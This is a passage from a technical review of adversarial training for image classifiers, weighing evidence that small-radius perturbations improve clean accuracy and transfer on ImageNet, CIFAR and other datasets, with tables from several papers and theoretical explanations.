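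They compared this with an ordinary pixel attack at 4/255 and with random changes, using ViT-B/16 on ImageNet.

| Training | Clean accuracy (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 79.92 | – |
| Random pixel noise | 79.72 | −0.20 |
| Random pyramid noise | 80.06 | +0.14 |
| Pixel attack, 4/255 | 80.42 | +0.50 |
| Pyramid attack | 81.71 | +1.79 |

Random changes of the same kinds did almost nothing, so the gain depends on choosing the perturbations adversarially. The pyramid attack also helped when Herrmann and colleagues pretrained on the much larger ImageNet-21K and then fine-tuned on clean ImageNet images. Accuracy was 84.42% with standard pretraining, 84.82% with the pixel attack and 85.35% with the pyramid attack.

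These gains depend on applying dropout to the adversarial images as well as the clean ones. Earlier methods applied it only to clean images, but Herrmann and colleagues switched off the same random parts of the network for both. Without dropout on the adversarial images, clean accuracy was 79.35% with the pixel attack and 79.43% with the pyramid attack, both about half a point below standard training.

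The effect also depends on the architecture. Training with the pixel attack lowered the accuracy of MLP-Mixer, a network without convolutions or attention, by 1.1 points, while training with the pyramid attack raised it by 1.0. On ResNet-50 with AdvProp's separate normalisation layers, the pixel and pyramid attacks raised accuracy by 0.7 and 0.8 points, respectively.

Another group, Chiang, Zhou and colleagues (2023), repeated the pyramid experiment on a smaller transformer, ViT-S/16, in *Universal Pyramid Adversarial Training for Improved ViT Performance*. They trained it for 300 epochs with basic augmentation, which only crops and flips images, and with strong augmentation, which also distorts images and blends pairs together. They also tested a less compute-intensive "universal" attack, which learns one perturbation for the whole dataset and updates it during the normal training pass.

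| Training | Hours | Basic augmentation (%) | Strong augmentation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 12.7 | 72.90 | 79.85 |
| Pyramid, 1 step | 36.5 | 73.52 | 79.46 |
| Pyramid, 2 steps | 49.3 | 73.95 | 79.87 |
| Pyramid, 3 steps | 61.8 | 74.68 | 80.19 |
| Pyramid, 4 steps | 75.4 | 74.80 | 80.04 |
| Pyramid, 5 steps | 88.9 | 74.18 | 80.10 |
| Universal pyramid | 26.6 | 74.57 | 80.28 |

Weak adversarial examples raised clean accuracy by up to 1.9 points with basic augmentation, which confirms the original result. With strong augmentation, the original attack added at most about 0.35 points, and a one-step attack lowered accuracy by 0.4 points. Strong augmentation alone added 7 points and took no extra training time.

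Chiang and colleagues also varied the radius of the universal attack from 2/255 to 12/255, with strong augmentation. The accuracy gain was smallest at 2/255 (0.04 points), peaked at 8/255 (0.43 points) and fell to 0.19 points at 12/255. Without the coarse blocks, the universal attack lowered accuracy by 0.04 to 0.21 points at every radius they tested.

They had no separate validation images, so they chose their settings by test accuracy. To check for overfitting, they tested the networks on ImageNet-V2 and found gains of 0.10 to 0.43 points. These gains are weak evidence against overfitting, because accuracy on ImageNet-V2 varies between runs of the same recipe with a standard deviation of about 0.23 points.

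### How much of the gain comes from the small radius?

Several of these experiments used the same radius, 4/255, and differed only in how the network used the adversarial images. The table shows the change in clean accuracy, in percentage points, relative to standard training.

| Network | Adversarial images only | Co-training, all shared | Co-training, some parameters separate |
|---|---|---|---|
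| EfficientNet-B3 | −3.5 | about −0.4 | +0.1 |
| EfficientNet-B7 | – | +0.6 | +0.7 |
| ResNet-50 | – | −3.2 | +0.4 |
| ViT-B16 | −5.8 | −0.3 | +0.9 |

For ViT-B16, adding clean images recovered 5.5 points and adding a second token recovered another 1.2. No change of radius in these papers changed ImageNet accuracy by that much. Lowering the radius from 4/255 to 1/255 raised B0's accuracy by 0.5 points and lowered B7's by 0.2. Small radii help small networks and some datasets, but most of the improvement over adversarial-only training comes from co-training and separate parameters.

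A small radius seems to be enough to raise clean accuracy. Accuracy improved for eight EfficientNets and on seven datasets at an L-infinity radius of 1/255, or one grey level. That radius counts as very small on 32×32 images by the convention used here, but on ImageNet-sized images it allows an L2 length of about 1.5, thirty times the radius of 0.05 at which Salman and colleagues found almost no loss. The closest thing to a co-training test at L2 radii near 0.05 is Kurakin and colleagues' L2 attack, which had no effect on accuracy.

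Neither AdvProp nor the experiments with two tokens include a control with a radius of zero. The two copies of each image would then be identical, so any gain would have to come from the separate parameters or the doubled batch. Separate parameters may help by themselves. When Xie and colleagues added a third set of normalisation layers, so that clean images with and without strong augmentation had separate ones, B0 rose from 77.6% to 77.9%. That is as large as the original gain from adversarial images, but they don't report a version with this split and no adversarial images.

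### Did the baselines get equal compute and tuning?

The adversarially trained models got more compute than the standard ones. An attack with k steps takes k passes through the network, and training on both clean and adversarial images takes two more, so the total is about k + 2 times the compute of standard training. This is seven times for AdvProp at 4/255 and four times for Rebuffi and colleagues' two-step method. Chiang and colleagues measured 88.9 hours for training with five steps and 12.7 for standard training, also a factor of seven.

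Herrmann and colleagues state that longer training does not improve their standard ViT-B/16, but this is only a partial answer because the same compute could also be used to train a larger network. B6 trained with AdvProp reached 84.8% accuracy, above the 84.5% of a standard B7, which needs about twice as many operations per image. This saves compute for anyone who runs the network many times, but training B6 with AdvProp takes over three times as much compute as training B7 without it.

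The adversarial runs were also often tuned over several radii, step counts or loss weights, while the baseline had one setting. Herrmann and colleagues' experiments with ViT-Ti/16, a very small transformer, show how much this can matter.

| Augmentation | Standard (%) | Pixel attack (%) | Pyramid attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | 63.58 | 64.66 | 65.49 |
| Stronger | 64.27 | 62.78 | 65.61 |

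Training with the pixel attack raises clean accuracy by 1.1 points under the weaker augmentation but lowers it by 1.5 points under the stronger one. When each method uses its better augmentation, the gain is 0.4 points for the pixel attack and 1.3 points for the pyramid attack.

A better baseline can also shrink the gain. Rebuffi and colleagues trained a standard ViT-B16 with a newer recipe and reached 82.64%, already above the 81.71% that Herrmann and colleagues got with the pyramid attack. When Rebuffi and colleagues used that attack with a fully shared network, accuracy rose to 83.14%, a gain of 0.5 points compared with 1.8 in the original work. Using two classification tokens still added 0.9 points to the same baseline, whose recipe already included heavy augmentation and several other regularisers. This is the best evidence that adversarial images can raise clean accuracy on ImageNet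 beyond what a good recipe achieves, but the radius was 4/255, the conventional value for ImageNet.

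## Why might small perturbations improve clean accuracy?

Training on altered images can raise accuracy on unaltered ones, and it isn't obvious why. In most explanations, the perturbations act as regularisation, meaning they stop the model from fitting accidental patterns in its training data. In others, adversarial images act as extra data or change which features the network learns.

### A penalty on the input gradient

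For a small perturbation δ, the loss changes almost linearly:

> L(θ, x + δ, y) ≈ L(θ, x, y) + δ · ∇L

Here ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. The attacker picks the δ of size ε that makes the last term largest. By the definition of the dual norm, this largest value is ε‖∇L‖*, so the worst-case loss is roughly

> L(θ, x, y) + ε‖∇L‖*

The penalty is ε times the length of the gradient under an L2 attack, and ε times the sum of the absolute values of its entries under an L-infinity attack. Both penalties favour functions whose loss changes slowly around the training images. This discourages memorising mislabelled images, because a network that memorises one must change its answer within a short distance, which requires a steep gradient.

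A logistic classifier with two input features shows how this works. Its loss is ln(1 + e^(−m)), where the margin m is the label times the weighted sum of the features. For the input (1, 0.2) with label +1, weights A = (2, 0) and B = (1.8, 1) both give a margin of 2 and a loss of 0.127. The L1 norm of the loss gradient with respect to the input is 0.119 times the L1 norm of the weights, or 0.238 for A and 0.334 for B. An L-infinity attack therefore increases the loss more for B, so adversarial training favors A, which gives the weaker feature zero weight.

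The exact worst-case loss is easy to compute here, because the attack lowers the margin by ε times the sum of the absolute weights.

| Radius | Loss added to A, approximate | Exact | Loss added to B, approximate | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0024 | 0.0024 | 0.0033 | 0.0034 |
| 0.1 | 0.024 | 0.026 | 0.033 | 0.038 |
| 0.5 | 0.119 | 0.186 | 0.167 | 0.311 |
| 1 | 0.238 | 0.566 | 0.334 | 1.044 |

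The approximation is good at 0.01, about 10% too low at 0.1, and less than half the true value at 1. It fails when the gradient changes a lot within the allowed ball. In a deep network, the loss can be flat at the training image and rise steeply just beyond it, which is how networks with catastrophic overfitting resist one-step attacks but not stronger ones.

The adversarial penalty differs from weight decay, which penalises the squared length of the weights. Doubling A to (4, 0) quadruples the weight-decay penalty but lowers the adversarial penalty from 0.238ε to 0.072ε, because the margin rises to 4. The adversarial penalty is close to zero on images that the network classifies correctly with high confidence.

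The expansion also makes a prediction about co-training. Half the clean loss plus half the adversarial loss is approximately

> L(θ, x, y) + (ε/2)‖∇L‖*

so co-training with all parameters shared should act like adversarial-only training at half the radius. The CIFAR-10 networks of Tsipras and colleagues allow a rough check. Co-training at an L-infinity radius of 4/255 gave 88.27% clean accuracy, while adversarial-only training gave 89.64% at 2/255 and 86.54% at 4/255. At 8/255, co-training gave 84.72%, against 86.54% for adversarial-only training at 4/255. Co-training did slightly worse than predicted both times, perhaps because the loss rises faster than linearly at these radii.

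### Bias and variance in linear regression

A penalty on sensitivity helps when it removes more random error than it adds systematic error. Suppose the true value of a weight is 1 and the estimate from the training data has variance v. Shrinking the estimate by a share s gives an expected squared error of

> s² + (1 − s)²v

The first term is the bias from shrinking, and the second is the remaining variance. With little data, v might be 1, and shrinking by 20% lowers the error from 1 to 0.68. With a lot of data, v might be 0.01, and the same shrinkage raises the error from 0.01 to 0.046. A very small shrinkage always helps a little, because bias grows with s² while variance falls in proportion to s. Even with a lot of data, shrinking by 0.1% lowers the error from 0.01 to 0.00998.

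Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani (2020), in *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression*, analysed this for adversarial training. Their inputs have p independent, normally distributed features, and the target is a weighted sum of these plus noise. They train on n examples against an L2 attack and let n and p grow with n/p fixed. The adversarial loss has the same closed form as in the earlier discussion of linear regression, with ε times the length of the weight vector added to the absolute error before squaring.

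When parameters outnumber examples, ordinary test error falls as the radius grows from small to moderate values. With finitely many examples, the fall can start only once the radius exceeds the interpolation threshold, because L2 training returns the standard model below it. The fall is steepest when the number of examples is close to the number of parameters, where standard training overfits the noise so severely that its error grows without limit. With ten examples per parameter, error barely changes at first, and Javanmard and colleagues put the start of the harmful effect at a radius of about 0.15. At that radius, the attack can shift a prediction made with the true weights by 15% of the standard deviation of the noise.

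They also derived the slope of the curve at zero for n/p above 1. If the true weights and the noise contribute equally to the target, and r stands for n/p, the test error is

> r/(r − 1) − 1.60 · ε · r/(r − 1)² + terms of order ε²

The best possible error on this scale is 1.

| Examples per parameter | Error with standard training | Reduction at a radius of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 3.00 | 0.096 |
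| 2 | 2.00 | 0.032 |
| 10 | 1.11 | 0.0020 |
| 100 | 1.01 | 0.00016 |

The slope is negative for any amount of data, so in this model a small enough radius always reduces clean error. With 100 examples per parameter, though, the improvement would be too small to notice.

The baseline in this calculation is ordinary least squares, which has no regularisation. Image classifiers normally train with weight decay and random crops. If those are well tuned, a little extra shrinkage has almost no effect, and if they are too strong, even a small amount reduces accuracy. The theory therefore predicts a gain only for models with too little regularisation.

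### Small and large training sets

Tsipras and colleagues tested the effect of sample size on real images by training networks on subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet. With few examples, adversarial training raised clean accuracy, clearly on MNIST but less so on the other two. As they added examples, the benefit shrank and then became a loss. A small benefit may remain on the full MNIST training set, where clean accuracy was 99.41% with adversarial training at an L2 radius of 0.5 and 99.31% without it, a difference of ten test images.

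An analysis of linear classifiers suggests one reason. In a small dataset, some features correlate with the label by chance, and standard training gives them weight. For an unrelated feature with standard deviation 1, this correlation is typically about 1/√n for n training examples, or 0.1 for 100 examples and 0.004 for 60,000. L-infinity adversarial training gives no weight to features whose correlation with the label is below roughly the radius ε, so a radius near 1/√n removes much of this noise. A much larger radius also removes features that carry real information.

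On this account, the best radius shrinks as the dataset grows. Ribeiro, Vävinggren and colleagues (2025), in *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features*, find the same scaling for kernel regression, which fits smooth curves by linear regression on a very large set of derived features. Their attacker perturbs those features instead of the input. They prove that a radius proportional to 1/√n gives error bounds similar to those of ridge regression on the same features.

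Scarce data do not always produce a gain, however. In *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy*, Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang (2022) constructed a problem with fewer examples than features in which adversarial training raises clean error at every radius. One feature gives the correct label without noise, and all the others are irrelevant. The attack can change only the informative feature. This makes that feature look weaker during training than it is, so the classifier relies more on chance patterns in the others. By their formula, with 1,000 features, 50 examples and an informative feature of ±6, clean error is essentially zero with standard training, about 2% at a radius of 4.5, and about 25% at 5.5.

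Whether weak adversarial training helps therefore depends on which features the attack alters. L-infinity attacks on images alter every pixel value, including uninformative ones, so they are less extreme than this example. But training against them will not necessarily penalise accidental features more than useful ones.

### Weak, medium and strong adversaries

Min, Chen and Karbasi (2020), in *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models*, asked whether more data always helps an adversarially trained model. They analysed two classes whose inputs follow normal distributions centred at +μ and −μ, with a loss that falls in proportion to the margin and a cap on the size of each weight. They proved that the answer depends on how ε compares with μ:

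- With a weak adversary (ε well below μ), every extra example lowers the clean loss.
- With a medium adversary (ε slightly below μ), the loss can fall, then rise, then fall again.
- With a strong adversary (ε at or above μ), more data eventually raises the loss and keeps raising it.

The case of a single input shows why. Let u be the training-set average of label times input, which tends towards μ. Standard training gives the weight the sign of u. Adversarial training does the same if |u| > ε, but otherwise it chooses the opposite sign, because the attack has reversed the apparent relationship between input and label. The table shows how often training finds the correct sign, calculated for μ = 1 and a standard deviation of 2, the values in the paper's simulation.

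| Training examples | ε = 0 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 0.9 | ε = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 68% | 66% | 63% |
| 4 | 84% | 78% | 67% | 57% |
| 16 | 98% | 86% | 60% | 37% |
| 100 | 100% | 99% | 69% | 16% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 94% | 0% |

At ε = 1.2, more data makes the classifier more likely to give the wrong answer. At ε = 0.9, the classifier does worse with sixteen examples than with four, because the average of sixteen is often positive but below 0.9.

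Standard training does at least as well as adversarial training in every row. This is true of the model in general, because u is more likely to fall between 0 and ε than between −ε and 0. "Weak" therefore refers to a regime where more data helps. The theorem does not support the idea that weak adversarial training beats standard training. It shows that the harm from a small radius can disappear as the dataset grows, which is the opposite of the trend in Tsipras and colleagues' experiments.

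The boundary between regimes depends on the data. In simulated linear regression, Min and colleagues found the boundary at a radius of 0.6 to 0.8 for normally distributed inputs, but between 4 and 7 for inputs that are positive whole numbers. They suggest that gaps between the possible inputs make the whole-number data harder to attack.

### Adversarial images as data augmentation

Random crops and flips improve accuracy by training the network to keep its answer the same when an image changes in ways that should not affect the answer. An adversarial image can be seen as another altered copy, chosen to maximize the network's current loss. If this is right, random noise should also help, though perhaps less, and the benefit of adversarial images should shrink when training already includes strong augmentation.

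The second prediction has good support. In Chiang and colleagues' experiments, pyramid training helped much less with strong augmentation than with basic augmentation. However, this result doesn't distinguish the augmentation explanation from the regularisation explanation, because strong augmentation also reduces overfitting.

In Herrmann and colleagues' experiments, adversarial perturbations raised clean accuracy and random pixel noise did not. This comparison is less informative than it looks, because noise of the same size is a much weaker intervention. Its positive and negative changes cancel on average, so it adds only a second-order penalty, which depends on the curvature of the loss. For classifier B above, moving each input up or down by 0.01 at random adds 0.00002 to the average loss, about 1/150 of what the attack adds. The noise would have to be about twelve times larger to match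 the attack. In an image with 150,000 values, the mismatch can be far greater.

A fair test would tune the noise level separately. Miyato and colleagues came close to this on artificial problems with 16 training points, where adversarial training still beat well-tuned random perturbations. This shows that adversarial perturbations have an advantage when data are very scarce. On ImageNet, the noise controls show only that adding a little noise doesn't produce the gain.

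### Feature purification

Allen-Zhu and Li (2020) argue in *Feature Purification* that adversarial training changes the features inside the network. They model each image as a combination of a few patterns from a large dictionary and train a network with one hidden layer. Each hidden unit learns a useful pattern, but gradient descent also gives it a small component along a mixture of nearly all the patterns, which they call a dense mixture.

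The mixture has little effect on clean images. With a dictionary of 10,000 patterns, a typical image of length 1 overlaps with an evenly spread mixture by about 1/√10,000, or 0.01. A perturbation of length 0.1 in the direction of the mixture overlaps by 0.1, ten times as much, and affects many hidden units at once. Adversarial training removes the mixtures and keeps most of each feature.

To test this on real networks, Allen-Zhu and Li trained AlexNet and ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10, then continued with adversarial training. They compared each unit's weights before and after each phase using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. They report that for most units the similarity was around 0.8 or more for adversarial training, but about 0.2 or less for standard training. The adversarial phase therefore adjusted existing features rather than replacing them.

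Purification differs from plain regularisation. In the purification model, neither unlimited data nor weight decay removes the dense mixtures, so neither can substitute for adversarial training. The theory predicts a gain in robustness but not in clean accuracy, because the network already classifies clean images almost perfectly before purification. If purification did improve clean accuracy, the gain should persist as the dataset grows and as experimenters tune weight decay.

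More recent work suggests that adversarial training can leave a network with fewer features. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) studies superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions. It reports that adversarially trained models drop easily perturbed features instead of purifying them. *Revisiting the Relationship between Adversarial and Clean Training* (2025) analyses images that contain two features of the same class. Learning the second feature always lowers clean training error, but it can raise adversarial error, in which case adversarial training does not favour learning it. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) starts from a similar premise and restricts the attack so that it leaves important parts of the image intact.

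All three explain why adversarial training lowers clean accuracy. Dropping features could raise it only if those features were misleading on new images, as chance correlations in a small dataset are. In that case, the feature account and the variance account describe the same effect. Experimenters could tell them apart by checking whether features differ between two networks of equal clean accuracy, one trained with tuned weight decay and the other with weak adversarial training.

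### Weight decay and sharpness-aware minimisation

The kernel experiments of Ribeiro and colleagues compare adversarial training directly with a well-tuned weight penalty. Their adversarial method with a default radius often performed about as well as ridge regression with a penalty chosen by cross-validation, which tries several strengths and keeps the one that predicts held-out data best. The adversarial loss for one example is

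> (|y − f(x)| + ε‖f‖)² = (y − f(x))² + 2ε|y − f(x)|·‖f‖ + ε²‖f‖²

where f is the fitted function and ‖f‖ measures how far it is from smooth. Ridge regression has only the first term and a multiple of the last. The middle term grows with the prediction errors, so noisier data automatically bring a stronger penalty. The practical advantage is less tuning, and the accuracy itself is about what ordinary regularisation can achieve.

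For deep networks, the closest rival is sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which perturbs the weights instead of the images. It minimises the worst loss within a distance ρ of the current weights:

> minimise over θ: average of [ max over ‖e‖ ≤ ρ of L(θ + e, x, y) ]

The same expansion as before turns this into the ordinary loss plus ρ times the length of the gradient with respect to the weights. The two methods are closely related because both perturbations change a layer's output. If a layer multiplies its input x by a matrix W, perturbing the input by δ adds Wδ to the output, and perturbing the matrix by E adds Ex.

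*On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2024) compared the two methods on CIFAR-100, using an 18-layer ResNet with weight decay in every run. Each figure is an average of three runs, with standard deviations below 0.5 points.

| Training | Clean accuracy (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.5 | – |
| SAM, ρ = 0.4 | 78.7 | +2.2 |
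| Adversarial only, L2 16/255 | 74.3 | −2.2 |
| Adversarial only, L2 32/255 | 72.5 | −4.0 |
| Adversarial only, L2 64/255 | 69.0 | −7.5 |
| Adversarial only, L-infinity 1/255 | 72.1 | −4.4 |

An L2 perturbation of size 16/255, or about 0.06, changes each value in a CIFAR image by 0.3 grey levels if spread evenly. Even at this radius, adversarial training lowered accuracy by as much as SAM raised it. Accuracy fell most per unit of radius at the smallest radius, with no sign of a gain near zero. CIFAR-100 has only 500 training images per class, and the network has far more parameters than images, so on a simple reading of the linear-regression result, accuracy should have improved. Weight decay may already have removed most of the variance that adversarial training could reduce.

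The gap was wider in segmentation, where the network labels every pixel. On the VOC2012 dataset, standard training scored 66.9, SAM scored 68.6 at best, and adversarial training at 1/255 scored 50.8.

Zhang and colleagues explain SAM with the model of strong and weak features described earlier. They show that adversarial training multiplies the relative weight on the strong feature by η/(η − ε), while SAM multiplies it by about 1 + ⅔ρ². With ρ = 0.4, SAM increases the relative weight by about 11%, the same as adversarial training does when ε is a tenth of η, the weak features' strength. This shift toward the strong feature may help explain why SAM makes networks somewhat more robust, but it can't explain the rise in clean accuracy, because in that model standard training already finds the best weights for clean inputs.

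These experiments leave out co-training, the version of adversarial training that has raised clean accuracy. No published study seems to compare co-training, SAM and a standard network with retuned weight decay on ImageNet. The tuning would matter because *Homogenization of ℓ₂-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions* (2026) notes that adversarial training is more sensitive than standard training to weight decay, learning rate and stopping time. A gradient penalty may also not fully explain the benefits of adversarial training, since Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021) found that penalising the gradient directly doesn't reproduce adversarial training's gains on corrupted images.

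### Which explanations fit ImageNet?

Salman and colleagues' results show hardly any gain in clean accuracy from adversarial-only training at very small L2 radii. The gains that need explaining come from co-training and range from a few tenths of a point to almost two points.

Reduced variance probably accounts for part of the gains in clean accuracy. Larger EfficientNets, which can overfit more easily, gained more than small ones and did best at larger radii. Vision transformers gained most when their augmentation was weak. With pretraining on the much larger ImageNet-21K, the gain from Herrmann and colleagues' pyramid attack fell from 1.8 to 0.9 points, as expected if more data leave less variance to remove. But the gain from their pixel attack hardly changed, from 0.5 to 0.4 points, which doesn't fit an effect limited to small samples.

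The gradient penalty also can't explain why separate parameters for clean and adversarial images matter, since a penalty on sensitivity should work without them. To first order, training on both kinds of image with all parameters shared at a radius of 1/255 should lower accuracy as much as adversarial-only training at 0.5/255, which lowered the accuracy of Salman and colleagues' networks by 1.2 to 3.7 points. With separate normalisation layers, all eight EfficientNets gained accuracy at 1/255. In ViT-B16, adding one token turned a small loss into a gain, although the shared network's catastrophic overfitting complicates that comparison.

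The augmentation account fits these results better if we add AdvProp's idea that clean and adversarial images follow different distributions and so need some separate parameters. It still doesn't predict the size of the gain or the best radius.

Chance correlations and excess variance convincingly explain the gains on small subsets of MNIST, in Miyato and colleagues' 16-point problems and in linear regression with few examples per parameter. ImageNet has 1.28 million training images, so the 1/√n rule would put the useful cut-off below 0.001 standard deviations of a feature. The standard deviation of single pixel values is roughly a quarter of the full range, so perturbations of 1/255 to 4/255 are about 18 to 70 times the cut-off. Pixels are a poor stand-in for the features of a deep network, but the comparison makes it unlikely that filtering out chance correlations produces the ImageNet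 gains.

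## Do models trained at small radii transfer better to other tasks?

The accuracies so far come from networks tested on the same kind of images they trained on. Many people instead adapt a network trained on ImageNet to a task with less data, which is called transfer learning. Training at a small radius barely changes ImageNet accuracy, but it could still make the network's features more useful for other tasks.

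To test this, Salman and colleagues trained their ImageNet networks and transferred each one to 12 image datasets in two ways. Fixed-feature transfer trains only a new last layer, while full-network transfer continues training all the weights. Both used 150 epochs of standard training on the new dataset, so the adversarial training took place only on ImageNet.

For each dataset, they searched over architectures, learning rates and radii for the best standard network and the best adversarially trained one. The adversarial search covers many more networks, so its best result is more likely to be partly due to luck. To guard against this, they chose the settings with one set of random seeds and then averaged ten new runs with different seeds. This removes luck from the transfer step but not from the ImageNet training, because they seem to have used only one ImageNet network per architecture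 and radius. A network that turned out well by chance would do well with both sets of seeds.

| Dataset | Fixed-feature, standard (%) | Fixed-feature, adversarial (%) | Full-network, standard (%) | Full-network, adversarial (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 38.52 | 44.24 | 86.19 | 86.26 |
| Birdsnap (birds) | 48.40 | 50.75 | 75.90 | 76.41 |
| CIFAR-10 | 81.29 | 95.50 | 97.72 | 98.70 |
| CIFAR-100 | 60.08 | 81.16 | 86.20 | 89.22 |
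| Caltech-101 (objects) | 90.01 | 92.54 | 94.85 | 95.67 |
| Caltech-256 (objects) | 82.87 | 85.16 | 86.54 | 87.92 |
| Cars | 44.54 | 51.35 | 91.37 | 91.37 |
| DTD (textures) | 70.32 | 70.38 | 76.11 | 77.05 |
| Flowers | 91.83 | 92.05 | 97.13 | 96.94 |
| Food | 65.73 | 69.32 | 88.61 | 89.10 |
| Pets | 91.92 | 92.08 | 94.43 | 94.36 |
| SUN397 (scenes) | 56.02 | 58.80 | 63.90 | 64.97 |

With fixed features, the adversarially trained networks did better on all 12 datasets, by an average of 5.2 points. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 account for more than half of the total gain across datasets. With full-network transfer, the average gain was 0.75 points. Eight of the 12 differences were statistically significant, all in favour of adversarial training, and the other four were not significant.

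### Radii of 0.1 and below

The best radius for many of these datasets was small. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity (2020)*, a survey of uses for adversarial robustness, concludes that smaller radii generally give networks that transfer better. Small radii also need to be compared with a radius of zero, so the table gives the change in ResNet-50's accuracy under full-network transfer, in percentage points, relative to the standard network.

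| Dataset | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 0.00 | −0.01 | +0.10 | −0.89 |
| Birdsnap | +0.14 | +0.01 | −0.05 | −0.16 |
| CIFAR-10 | +0.06 | +0.32 | +0.23 | +0.39 |
| CIFAR-100 | +0.18 | +0.43 | +0.42 | +0.78 |
| Caltech-101 | +0.40 | +1.11 | +0.76 | +0.85 |
| Caltech-256 | +0.11 | +0.18 | +0.35 | −0.15 |
| Cars | −0.32 | −0.14 | −0.45 | −0.74 |
| DTD | −0.32 | −0.55 | −1.07 | −1.53 |
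| Flowers | +0.16 | −0.15 | −0.12 | −0.45 |
| Food | −0.15 | −0.12 | −0.11 | −0.17 |
| Pets | +0.12 | +0.01 | +0.10 | −0.15 |
| SUN397 | −0.12 | −0.31 | −0.35 | −0.74 |
| Average | +0.02 | +0.07 | −0.02 | −0.25 |

On average, a very small radius made no difference. Accuracy on Caltech-101 rose by about a point at 0.03, but the same radius lowered it by 0.8 points for ResNet-18 and 0.2 points for WRN-50-2, so the gain may be chance. Accuracy on DTD fell steadily as the radius grew. That is plausible for a dataset of textures, because its classes differ mainly in fine detail. However, DTD has only 1,880 test images, and its accuracies are noisy.

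The gains on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are more convincing because they keep growing with the radius. ResNet-50's accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose from 85.02% with standard training to 85.80% at 0.1, 87.10% at 1 and 87.26% at 3, then fell to 86.43% at 5. For these two datasets, very small radii give only a fraction of the gain that larger radii can give.

Averaging over all 12 datasets for each architecture gives the following changes, again in percentage points.

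| Network | Transfer | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Fixed-feature | −0.3 | +0.6 | +0.7 | +1.3 |
| ResNet-50 | Fixed-feature | +0.8 | +0.1 | +1.3 | +1.4 |
| WRN-50-2 | Fixed-feature | −1.0 | +0.4 | −0.1 | +0.8 |
| WRN-50-4 | Fixed-feature | +4.7 | +5.1 | +5.1 | +5.0 |
| ResNet-18 | Full-network | −0.3 | −0.4 | −0.3 | −0.6 |
| ResNet-50 | Full-network | 0.0 | +0.1 | 0.0 | −0.2 |
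| WRN-50-2 | Full-network | +0.1 | 0.0 | +0.1 | −0.1 |
| WRN-50-4 | Full-network | +0.8 | +0.7 | +0.7 | +0.7 |

For the three narrower networks, the fixed-feature gains come almost entirely from the two CIFAR datasets. On the other ten datasets, their average change was within about 0.2 points of zero at all four radii. Only WRN-50-4 gained across a broad range of datasets, and it gained nearly as much at 0.01 as at 0.1.

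### The jump in the widest network

WRN-50-4's results look odd when set beside the others. These are the fixed-feature accuracies on CIFAR-100, in percent.

| L2 radius | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 | WRN-50-2 | WRN-50-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 54.58 | 57.94 | 60.14 | 57.68 |
| 0.01 | 53.92 | 60.06 | 59.52 | 72.88 |
| 0.03 | 58.70 | 60.76 | 63.12 | 73.79 |
| 0.05 | 58.51 | 63.13 | 63.55 | 74.06 |
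| 0.1 | 63.60 | 65.61 | 67.51 | 75.68 |
| 0.5 | 70.58 | 74.18 | 75.11 | 77.23 |
| 1 | 72.60 | 77.14 | 78.07 | 78.73 |
| 3 | 73.91 | 79.43 | 80.61 | 81.08 |

A perturbation of length 0.01, spread evenly over an ImageNet-sized image, changes each pixel value by less than a hundredth of a grey level. Training against perturbations of this size raised WRN-50-4's accuracy by 15.2 points, while the accuracy of the three other networks changed by about 2 points or less. Making the radius ten times larger added only 2.8 more points for WRN-50-4. ResNet-50 needed a radius of about 0.4 to reach the accuracy that WRN-50-4 reached at 0.01.

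Random variation in the transfer step can't explain this. Salman and colleagues transferred the ResNet-18s and ResNet-50s to CIFAR-100 a second time for another experiment, and no accuracy changed by more than 0.23 points. (A separate table gives 55.57% instead of 57.94% for the standard ResNet-50, so some detail of the setup changes accuracy by a couple of points.) ImageNet accuracy can't explain it either, since it was almost the same for both networks.

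The simplest explanation is that the standard WRN-50-4 differs from the nine adversarially trained ones in some way unrelated to the perturbations. The paper's main text mentions a coarser grid of radii for WRN-50-4, due to limited compute, but the appendix lists all ten radii. Salman and colleagues may have added some of these networks later, perhaps with different software or settings. The published tables can't confirm this guess.

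Without any adversarial training, a difference in procedure can raise a standard network's accuracy by about as much as WRN-50-4 gained at a radius of 0.01. In *Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning*, Shafahi, Saadatpanah and colleagues (2019) also fitted a new last layer to a standard ImageNet ResNet-50. They got 90.49% on CIFAR-10 and 72.84% on CIFAR-100, which is 10.9 and 14.9 points above Salman and colleagues' results for the same architecture. WRN-50-4's gains were 10.1 and 15.2 points.

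Batch normalisation is one possible explanation. In fixed-feature transfer, Salman and colleagues froze the weights but not the batch statistics, so the "fixed" features shifted during training as the running means and standard deviations adapted to the new dataset. The shift could be large because CIFAR images enlarged to ImageNet size are blurry and unlike ImageNet photographs, and a run that handled the statistics differently could reach quite different accuracy. Batch normalisation can't be the full explanation, because WRN-50-4 still gained 2.7 points on CIFAR-100 at a radius of 0.01 in full-network transfer, which updates everything anyway.

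The main results depend heavily on this network. It has the best adversarially trained result in the appendix on all 12 datasets with fixed features, and on ten of 12 with full-network transfer. Leaving it out of both sides of the comparison gives the following average gains, in percentage points.

| Transfer | Datasets | Headline gain | Gain without WRN-50-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-feature | CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | 17.65 | 17.18 |
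| Fixed-feature | The other ten | 2.65 | 0.78 |
| Full-network | CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | 2.00 | 1.85 |
| Full-network | The other ten | 0.50 | 0.25 |

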